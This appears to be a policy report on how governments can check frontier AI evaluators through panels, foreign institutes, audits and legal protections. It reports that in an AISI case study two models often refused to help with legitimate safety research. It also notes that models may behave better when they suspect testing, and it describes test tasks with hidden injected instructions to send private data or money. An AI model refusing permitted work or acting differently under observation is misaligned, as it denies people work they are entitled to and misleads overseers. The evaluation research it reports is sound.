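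At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU or the associated countries of the European Free Trade Association, with one to three from each country, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. These rules probably make governments more willing to trust the panel, and they prevent any one country's researchers from dominating it. They also limit how many experts the Commission can appoint from the United States and Britain, which each supplied two members and have much of the world's experience of testing frontier models.

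The panel's distinctive power is to issue a *qualified alert*, a formal, reasoned warning to the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the law's systemic-risk category. The Commission can then demand documents and have the model tested, and any outside experts it appoints may come from the panel. An alert can therefore lead to a full assessment of a model that the AI Office had already cleared or never examined.

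The law allows the Commission to do all this after an alert but doesn't require it to. The panel also has no right to a copy of the model. If members need information from a developer, they have to ask the Commission to request it. So if the panel suspected the AI Office of a mistake, it would depend for evidence on the Commission, which the office is part of.

The panel has done little in public so far. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of AI models, whether humans can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page, updated on 5 November, lists no qualified alert and no appointment of outside experts to test a model. The panel may have sent an alert confidentially, and the Commission's enforcement powers are still new.

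A panel is best suited to a danger that builds up over several models or falls between two agencies' duties, because its members don't have to wait to be assigned a test. It is poorly suited to an emergency. American officials issued a ban roughly a day after Amazon's warning about Fable, and 60 part-time experts would struggle to agree that quickly. A government that wanted their advice in such a case would need a few members on call, with permission to see the evidence immediately.

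### Who picks the reviewers

The CIA's "Team B" is a well-known example of a second reviewer whose conclusions were easy to predict from its membership. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed that independent experts write their own estimate of Soviet forces using the same secret data as the government's analysts, who became "Team A". George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, approved the experiment in May 1976 over his top analysts' objections. According to Military Wiki's *Team B*, it involved 16 experts in three groups, one each on Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the Soviet leaders' aims.

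Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group on Soviet aims, which became famous. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that he hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator who had become a leading critic of American policy towards Moscow. Advisers who doubted the official estimates had proposed the review, the intelligence director had approved it, and Pipes helped to recruit the team's members. Nobody seems to have been responsible for making sure that the members disagreed with each other.

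The group's report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (CIA, 1976), argued that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that American analysts had missed this by assuming that Soviet leaders thought as they did. It forecast that the Soviets would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The journalist Fareed Zakaria later pointed out that they had 235. The report also suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a new way of detecting submarines. It based this partly on the fact that Americans had found no sign of one despite heavy Soviet research.

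The experiment turned out worse than the bomber figures suggest. A 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had themselves overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. Team A was already too alarmed on that question, and Team B pushed it further from the truth.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American intelligence still suffers from faults the team identified, such as rivalry between agencies and looking at each weapons programme in isolation. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a commentary in the agency's files, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic", but accepted the team's main complaint that analysts had done too little to understand what motivated Soviet military policy. A team can correctly identify a method's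 weaknesses and still produce worse estimates than the people who use it.

Critics blamed the choice of members. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, wrote that the group consisted entirely of "individuals who made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm" (quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*). He also thought no group of outsiders could usefully analyse Soviet aims. The historian Anne Cahn observed that the group's main conclusions had already appeared in public many times. The Senate intelligence committee's 1978 report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, did not settle the argument, and Senators Gary Hart, Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop each attached separate views to it.

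A one-sided AI panel would have the same defect. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a flag from the ordinary reviewer raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 47%. Suppose a panel of committed pessimists flags 98% of dangerous models but also 80% of acceptable ones. Its warning raises the chance only to 12%, so a minister learns almost nothing from it. If the panel clears a model, however, the chance falls to about 1%, compared with 2.4% after the ordinary reviewer clears one. With a panel of optimists chosen by a minister who wants a quick release, only the warnings would be very informative.

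A government can reduce the problem by separating the people who want a review from the people who appoint the reviewers. The EU's open call for applications is one way to do this. Reviewers could also write down what they expect to find before they see any results. If they all expect the same answer, the appointing official can add people who don't. Adding them matters most when the question is how much danger is acceptable, because experiments can't settle that.

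### A country with one evaluation team

Suppose a small country has 20 people who can evaluate frontier models. At EMA's ratio, a full second team would need about 17 more, and the country probably couldn't find them, let alone pay them. It could still pay for a review of the team's work and a small panel.

The country could hire three reviewers and put them in another agency, such as its computer-security authority. Sandia has a cheaper version, in which technical staff spend up to three years in a separate assessment group that reports to the laboratory's director. But the National Academies warned that reviewers from inside an organisation can be too close to the work to see its weaknesses. Putting the three reviewers in another agency and replacing one each year would make them less likely to absorb the evaluators' habits.

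They would read the test plan before the evaluation begins, when it is still easy to add a missing test. Once the tests finish, they would write a provisional verdict from the raw records before seeing the evaluators' conclusions. They would then rerun a few tests with different instructions or a longer time limit. Their note would go to the minister with the main report. Because three people can't do this for every model, they could concentrate on models close to a danger threshold, plus a few chosen at random so that the evaluators never know which work will be reviewed.

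For the alarm, the country could appoint eight or ten part-time experts, including retired officials and at least a few people from other fields. The American military command responsible for nuclear weapons has a similar annual review by retired weapons designers and officers. The review doesn't go into great technical depth, but the National Academies reported that it had identified subjects for the laboratories to study or watch more closely. In the small country, any three members might be able to send the evaluators a written warning, which the evaluators would have to answer within two weeks. The threshold for sending a warning should be low because an alarm at this stage leads only to more investigation.

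Neither the reviewers nor the panel would build new tests, so the country would still be exposed to design errors in its own tests. To reduce this risk, it could copy EMA, which encourages multinational assessment teams and divides the fee among the members' regulators. Four small countries could each build one demanding test, for instance in computer security or biology, and share all four. The country could also ask a foreign institute for a full second assessment of any model that seemed close to a serious threshold.

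## Using reviewers outside the government

Britain's AISI tests many American AI models before release, as CAISI does, but it answers to British ministers. Its tests give those models a second official review that the US government neither orders nor pays for. Private evaluators can provide another outside opinion, though the developer usually chooses and pays them. Either kind of reviewer could help a government whose own evaluator goes unchallenged, if the reviewer can keep its access to the models after reporting unfavorable results.

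### Britain's check on American models

When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, it allowed only one body outside the United States, AISI, to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Within a week, AISI published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. In 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that, by CEPA's account, would have let users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before release, although AISI had no power to make it do so.

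AISI also seems to find vulnerabilities that CAISI doesn't. In the 2026 safety documents that Transformer compared, companies credited AISI with finding several and CAISI with none. A useful second reviewer would have a record like this, but it is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because the companies decided whom to credit and some of CAISI's findings may be secret. If the weakness in Fable that Amazon reported was real, both bodies missed it.

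CAISI and AISI aren't fully separate either. They have agreed to share research and model testing, and both have recruited from the companies whose models they test. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and AISI hired staff from Google DeepMind. Sharing probably makes both institutes better at testing, but it also raises the risk that they make the same errors.

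A government institute can run the same test on rival companies' models, including unreleased ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one such test, in which models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and had chances to sabotage safety research. None of the four models tested, three from Anthropic (including a pre-release version) and OpenAI's GPT-5, sabotaged the research, though two of the Anthropic models often refused to help with safety research they described as inappropriate or concerning. AISI tried only a limited set of scenarios and acknowledged that models might behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Still, the results let readers compare the two companies' models without relying on either company's account.

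A foreign reviewer can easily lose its access. A developer can decline to supply its next model, and the American government can probably forbid the developer from supplying it. The order that took Fable offline in June required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, which on its face includes AISI's testers. Congress therefore couldn't count on a British second opinion in a dispute if the White House opposed getting one.

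British ministers need someone to check AISI. CAISI could repeat AISI's tests, but the US administration has stopped it from publishing assessments. The EU AI Office may be a better candidate. It has the legal power to demand access to a model, so it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, and it has already run computer-security tests with AISI. The two would first have to agree on how to share confidential results.

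### A joint test by nine institutes

AISI and nine other official bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its members have published three joint tests, the last of which took place in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later test.

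In the first joint exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff ran three standard tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a public model from Meta. They knew that two of the tests were probably too easy, but according to Singapore AISI, they mainly wanted to learn how to run tests together.

The third was more ambitious and covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. All ten members except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two halves, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other led by Britain on computer security.

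Singapore's half had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's private data or money to a third party. A third group was ambiguous or risky in a way the user might not have noticed, such as posting a list of tweets when one included a password. Singapore ran two unnamed models through the tasks, and the other institutes graded the results in their own languages. Two other AI models also graded every run.

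The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. The smaller one passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Failing a task didn't always mean doing harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it couldn't operate the tools. The differences between languages are hard to interpret because each result came from a single run, translation mistakes broke some of the tools, and graders for different languages often differed in how strict they were or how readily they left cases unmarked.

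The two AI graders often disagreed with the human graders, one on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people tended to fail it for going part of the way, while an AI grader might pass it because it hadn't finished. In Mandarin, though, both AI graders were stricter than people. Two institutes could therefore report quite different levels of danger from identical records just because one used human graders and the other used a model.

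In the other half, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran hacking exercises on two open models, with ten attempts at each exercise. They started from common settings and changed one at a time. The choice of exercises mattered most. One model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on a set called InterCode but only about 11% on a harder set called Cybench. Rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference. Doubling the computing budget hardly helped either, although this model had run out of budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. AISI's later work with Irregular found that bigger budgets did let models solve more tasks. This is probably because newer models make better use of extra time, so evaluators need to recheck their findings about testing methods.

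Chance also affected the results. The other model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode exercises on some attempts and failed them on others. Two institutes that each tried every exercise once could easily disagree about which ones the model can do, even if neither made a mistake.

The exercises contained mistakes. In one, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Another institute could have repeated that exercise perfectly and got the same misleading result. For Cybench, all three institutes used a version of the exercises written by CAISI, an American body that took no part in the test, so a mistake by CAISI could have affected everyone's results. Joint tests of this kind are good for learning which settings matter, but they are a poor substitute for two institutes building separate tests of the same danger.

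The joint tests also make the pool of potential second reviewers look larger than it is. Seah and colleagues report that six of the nine participants ran models themselves. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three joint tests. They caution that the two countries may have chosen this division of work, and that the published reports may leave things out. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. That would give more countries practice at doing a whole evaluation alone, which they would need to contradict Britain or Singapore.

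### Who hires the private evaluators

Private evaluators include Irregular, Apollo Research and METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests whether models can copy themselves and operate on their own. These evaluators can have skills that a government lacks, but they usually work on the developer's terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two common arrangements, one in which the developer invites an evaluator in and another in which it also commissions and pays for the work. Either way, the developer largely decides what the evaluator tests, how long it gets and what it may publish, and can choose not to invite it back.

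A paying client can also shop around for a favorable review. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to grade generously, and investors relied on grades that understated the risk. An AI developer that dislikes one evaluator's report could likewise hire a different evaluator for its next model.

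In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to provide some of these evaluators. They should see much more than they would in a rushed outside test. But the company still invites them, and Kalkar and colleagues report that there have already been tensions over publishing findings. Anthropic has promised only "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves a lot of room to argue about what is enough.

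### Four plans for outside audits

In the White House accord, six companies promised an external audit of whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Controls can work as intended and still miss a danger they weren't designed to catch, so an auditor who did only what the accord requires might never test whether a model is dangerous.

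NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards themselves. Even so, the accord marks a change in the administration's attitude. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, formerly the president's chief adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An administration with these suspicions might want to pick the auditors itself, which would make them independent of the developers but leave them open to political influence.

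Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, focused on catastrophic risks. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but no public body is responsible for approving them. It isn't clear how an auditor can be financially independent of a company that pays its fee, or whether one that earns most of its income from a single developer would qualify. A developer could probably replace an auditor it disliked, but it would still have to be audited.

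The draft Great American AI Act would create a national system of *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers or their models. CAISI would license them, and they would audit frontier developers twice a year. Developers would need a licensed auditor but, Transformer notes, would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft stalled over a provision that would override some state laws. A separate bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would also require checks by licensed IVOs every six months.

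Making CAISI the licensing body could discourage IVOs from challenging CAISI's own work. Kalkar and colleagues argue that whoever licenses evaluators should not also carry out evaluations, and CAISI carries them out. An IVO that found a model dangerous after CAISI had cleared it would be contradicting the agency that controls its licence. It might still report the finding, but a separate licensing body would make that easier.

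In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse so that developers could not choose their own auditors. It would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies and decide which companies each auditor reviews. They favour private auditors under federal oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent. The weakness is that participation would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report might stay out unless its customers or insurers treated that as a warning sign.

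| Plan | Status | Who approves auditors | Who chooses one for each developer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Nobody | Not specified; developers choose now | Not specified; developers pay now |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Nobody | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Great American AI Act | Stalled draft | CAISI | Presumably the developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer |
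| Proposed clearinghouse | Proposal; companies opt in | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Companies, through fees |

Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to pay into a common fund. The fund's administrator would choose auditors from competing bids and pay them for completing stages of the work, whatever they found. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto. This reserve may be the most useful idea in the paper for a government whose evaluator nobody else checks, because money for a second review would be set aside before anyone knew which model would need one.

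Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to such a fund. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, so one company's share could exceed CAISI's regular budget.

Money wouldn't resolve every question. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much secrecy developers need during an audit, or how often auditors should update their methods when leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. It is also unclear how to detect political or ideological bias, which a declaration of shareholdings doesn't reveal. They want IVOs to cover everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, since a model that screens job applicants can do harm even if it can't carry out a cyberattack. This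 aim is reasonable, but it would spread a small number of evaluators over many more products.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on the experiment and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution, and could drop that auditor after a year.

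The researchers left 240 plants under this system and moved 233 to a new one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An independent technical agency then made *back-checks*, visiting a random sample of these plants, usually within a couple of weeks, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

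Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (fine airborne particles), when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues. The auditors must therefore have hidden at least 88% of the offenders. A second auditor hired on the same terms would have added little, because it would have had the same reason to please the plant.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. On average, the new auditors' reports were statistically indistinguishable from the truth. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* reports that plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollutants. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of the others.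 In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring random assignment.

The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because the treated plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Central payment might achieve little if plants could still pick their auditors, and a lazy auditor assigned at random might still invent readings if nobody went back to check. A government that copies only the cheapest part therefore shouldn't expect the whole effect.

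Honest reports also went to a regulator that could close plants or shut off their water and electricity. The dirtiest plants, which were at serious risk of these penalties, made most of the pollution cuts. The White House accord gives officials no comparable penalty, and the Great American AI Act would let developers ignore their auditors' advice. OpenAI did fix the weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5, even though it faced no threat of a penalty. But a developer may be less cooperative when the only fix is to delay a valuable product.

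### With only a few qualified auditors

Gujarat had enough auditors to share out among hundreds of plants, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and fewer still can test for a particular danger such as help with biological weapons. Suppose only three can run such a test. If a fund assigns one at random and a second does the back-check, one is left to settle a disagreement. If one of the three is ruled out because it helped the developer design its safeguards, there is no one left to do that.

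A small group of evaluators also weakens random assignment. A developer that releases several models a year would soon have dealt with all three evaluators, and could offer their staff jobs. The evaluators would check each other's work repeatedly, so they might go easy on a colleague who will check them next, or be harsh on a competitor. Kalkar and colleagues also note that many evaluators share professional circles and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. Random assignment doesn't correct for views that all the evaluators share, even though it stops a developer from buying a favourable opinion.

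The Gujarat researchers avoided part of this problem by having a separate technical agency do the back-checks. In AI, a government institute could do them, or a foreign institute could when the auditor or the developer is too close to the home government. An institute with a few dozen testers can't audit every developer twice a year, but it could recheck a sample of what private auditors report. This arrangement also suits governments that already have an evaluation body, because the private auditor's report gives ministers a second view of models that the body has tested itself.

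Back-checks would have to work differently for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney in the same way, but a failed attempt to make a model misbehave may only mean that the team didn't try hard enough. If an auditor reports a danger, the back-checkers can replay the recorded attack to see whether it works. If the auditor reports that a model is safe, the back-checkers should try new attacks.

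A bonus for accuracy is also harder to arrange, because someone has to know the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding tests of evaluators' skill among their ordinary work, as forensic laboratories do. A developer could, for instance, supply a model with a deliberate weakness that only the fund's administrator knew about. This would measure how often each auditor misses a known problem, but not a kind of problem that nobody has thought of.

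There are too few frontier developers for a government to repeat the Gujarat experiment on them and expect a clear statistical answer, but it could still copy the method. For example, when the first Illinois audits arrive in 2028, a public institute could repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests, and the state could stop accepting the work of auditors whose favourable findings keep failing the check. Illinois would first need to change its law, because nobody there is currently responsible for approving auditors or withdrawing approval.

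## Protecting both bodies through law, money and the right to publish

A public institute can recheck other people's tests only if it is free to report what it finds, and a politician who dislikes the findings may control its staff, budget and website. NASA has had to protect reviewers from a similar pressure. Independent teams check the software for its missions, work known as independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* uses a definition from the engineering society IEEE that divides independence into three parts:

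- *Technical independence* means that the checkers use their own expertise to assess the developer's work.
- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation runs the checks and decides what to examine, how, when, and which problems to pursue.
- *Financial independence* means that an organisation outside the project controls the budget for the checks.

An AI evaluator with its own experts, tests and copy of a model would be technically independent. It would still lack managerial independence if a minister decided which models it tested, and financial independence if the minister could cut its budget after an unwelcome report.

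NASA funds its programme of independent software checks centrally, although projects can also buy services from it. NASA says leaving the funding to projects would be risky because most of them think ordinary checks are enough and don't recognise what independence adds. The National Academies warned in 1993 that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent checks just when the software needs more of them. NASA now requires approval from its chief of safety and mission assurance for such reductions.

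These arrangements protect the checkers from the project, but the checkers still belong to NASA. Government AI evaluators can face pressure from higher up, because one minister or president may be able to dismiss, defund or silence every official body that tests a model. A second reviewer then adds much less than it seems to. In the earlier example, two reviewers who made unrelated mistakes and could each hold a model let through an average of 0.4 of the 10 dangerous models. If a minister who wants quick releases suppresses all warnings about a quarter of the models, the average rises to 2.8, which is worse than the 2 that a single reviewer would miss if nobody could silence it. If the minister could silence only one of the two reviewers, the average would be 0.8.

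### The American centre in 2026

The American centre had little protection of this kind, and in 2026 the White House intervened in its leadership, its announcements and its reports. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre, then called CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, Transformer reported. Some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy in President Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

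In May an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI disappeared from the website. The Commerce Department did not explain why, but the Journal's sources said the White House had ordered the removal while it finished Executive Order 14409. The agreements may have remained in force, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all three companies among the centre's partners that summer.

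In June, the week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre continued to test models for the government. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over evaluations. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

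Fall resigned after about three months, and the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, so the official who supervises the centre now also runs it. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre's name changed to CAISSI after Trump started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In October, he set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and it reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

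Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent director. Its reports were on hold, but some of its work reached the public in October, when its partner Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Others can use a benchmark to test models, but they can't learn from it what the centre concluded about any particular model.

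Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. Toh said this approach pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing still has if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

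Defenders of the new arrangement hope it will give the centre money, which had not arrived by November, and the influence it lacked during the Mythos and Fable ban. But it isn't clear why more influence should require publishing less. Britain's AISI is close to the prime minister and still publishes results.

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. Transformer gives a figure of about $15 million, which includes one year's share of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for upgrading computer systems. The loan is spread over two years. Comparisons with AISI differ for the same reason. AISI gets about eight times as much as the American centre according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as much according to Transformer. Both ratios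 imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can count on, since the loan is temporary.

### Britain's institute has money but no statute

AISI has much more money than its American counterpart but no firmer legal basis. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham abolished on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. No statute created AISI, so Burnham could move it without asking Parliament to change the law. A less supportive prime minister could presumably shrink or close it in the same way.

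Reorganising an evaluation body can do harm even when the government supports its work. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use more AI, so the officials who test the models now work in the same department as officials who promote their use.

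A large budget can also shrink without a public decision. In its spending plan for 2026–27, DSIT told Parliament that allocations might change during the year and that ministers would decide how to redeploy unspent money. The Cabinet Office may manage its budget differently, but no law reserves any of it for AISI.

AISI's leadership still overlaps with the prime minister's advisers, though less than before. At the end of September, Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons. She is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

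The biggest threat to AISI's work in 2026 came from the American government. In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI wrote in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that in October, after weeks of talks with the American government and the developers, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI had kept its access and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House had halted its own evaluator's reports in June and, if Politico was right, tried to delay a foreign evaluator's tests three months later. The American government could therefore obstruct two official evaluators of American models, even though one worked for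 Britain.

AISI had little protection because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it can't compel companies to share models. In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill to fill ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models. Under the committee's plan, AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be a second public body with a reason to examine AISI's evidence closely, since it would have to defend any ban based on that evidence.

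The government has not committed to the plan. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no timetable or new regulatory power. A British law also might not settle a dispute with Washington, because Britain could order an American developer to hand over a model while the US government ordered it to keep the model in the United States.

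### What the House bill would protect

A president alone can quickly issue, rewrite or revoke an executive order. A statute takes longer to pass, but only Congress can repeal it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the main attempt to give the American centre a statutory basis. It would keep the centre inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

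| | American centre now | Under the House bill | Britain's AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None of its own | Statute that expires after five years | None of its own |
| Director | No fixed term | No fixed term; Commerce Secretary appoints | No fixed term in law |
| Annual money | Up to $10 million, plus a temporary loan | Up to $20 million, if Congress appropriates it | Roughly $80–90 million |
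| Publishing evaluations | Halted by officials in June 2026 | Director may publish | By AISI's own practice |
| Reporting to the legislature | No duty in statute | Commerce Secretary reports yearly | No duty in statute; ministers answer questions |

If the bill had been law at the start of 2026, officials could not have closed the centre or changed its legal name without Congress. It would not have protected Burns, because it gives the director no fixed term and doesn't restrict the reasons for dismissal. It might have made the June halt harder, because it lets the director decide whether to publish. Officials would have needed the director's agreement, or a new director who would agree.

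The bill would do more to increase the centre's influence. The director would join any White House process on AI policy involving several agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office. The centre could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns.

One clause could weaken the centre's public role. The centre could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent, no government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities, and the information would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. These protections make sense for trade secrets that a company has volunteered, but a developer might argue that they also cover the results of tests on a model it supplied. If a court agreed, the developer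 could keep unfavourable results from the public, and officials could not use them to justify restricting the model.

The bill has wide support but little time left to pass. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 18 June with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP, a physics organisation that tracks science bills. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later, after what it called technical changes and additions on AI agents, interpretability and AI that does AI research. The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to combine it with other bills for a vote in December.

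Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. In February, a bipartisan group of senators also proposed putting the centre into law, MeriTalk reported.

### Terms of office and budgets

A fixed term would let a director publish bad news with less fear of dismissal. The director of the Congressional Budget Office has a four-year term, and only Congress can end it early. Such protection is harder to arrange inside the executive branch, where presidents have wide power to dismiss officials. A weaker rule requires the president to notify Congress before dismissing an official and explain why, but it can fail. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate waste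 and misconduct in federal agencies, without giving the 30 days' notice the law required.

A board is harder to silence than one director, because removing a single member leaves the others in place. A Republican bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. The published criteria would help outsiders notice if the board avoided an awkward case. However, the majority-vote rule might let a president who appointed most of the members stop an investigation through them.

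For two evaluation bodies, it probably matters most that different people appoint their heads. If the Commerce Secretary appointed one and congressional leaders chose the other, no one person could replace both at once. The heads' terms should also end in different years.

An evaluator's funding needs similar protection. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and an evaluator that doesn't know its budget beyond the current year will struggle to start such projects or recruit people for them. The House bill would authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre's statute would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last year of authorised funding.

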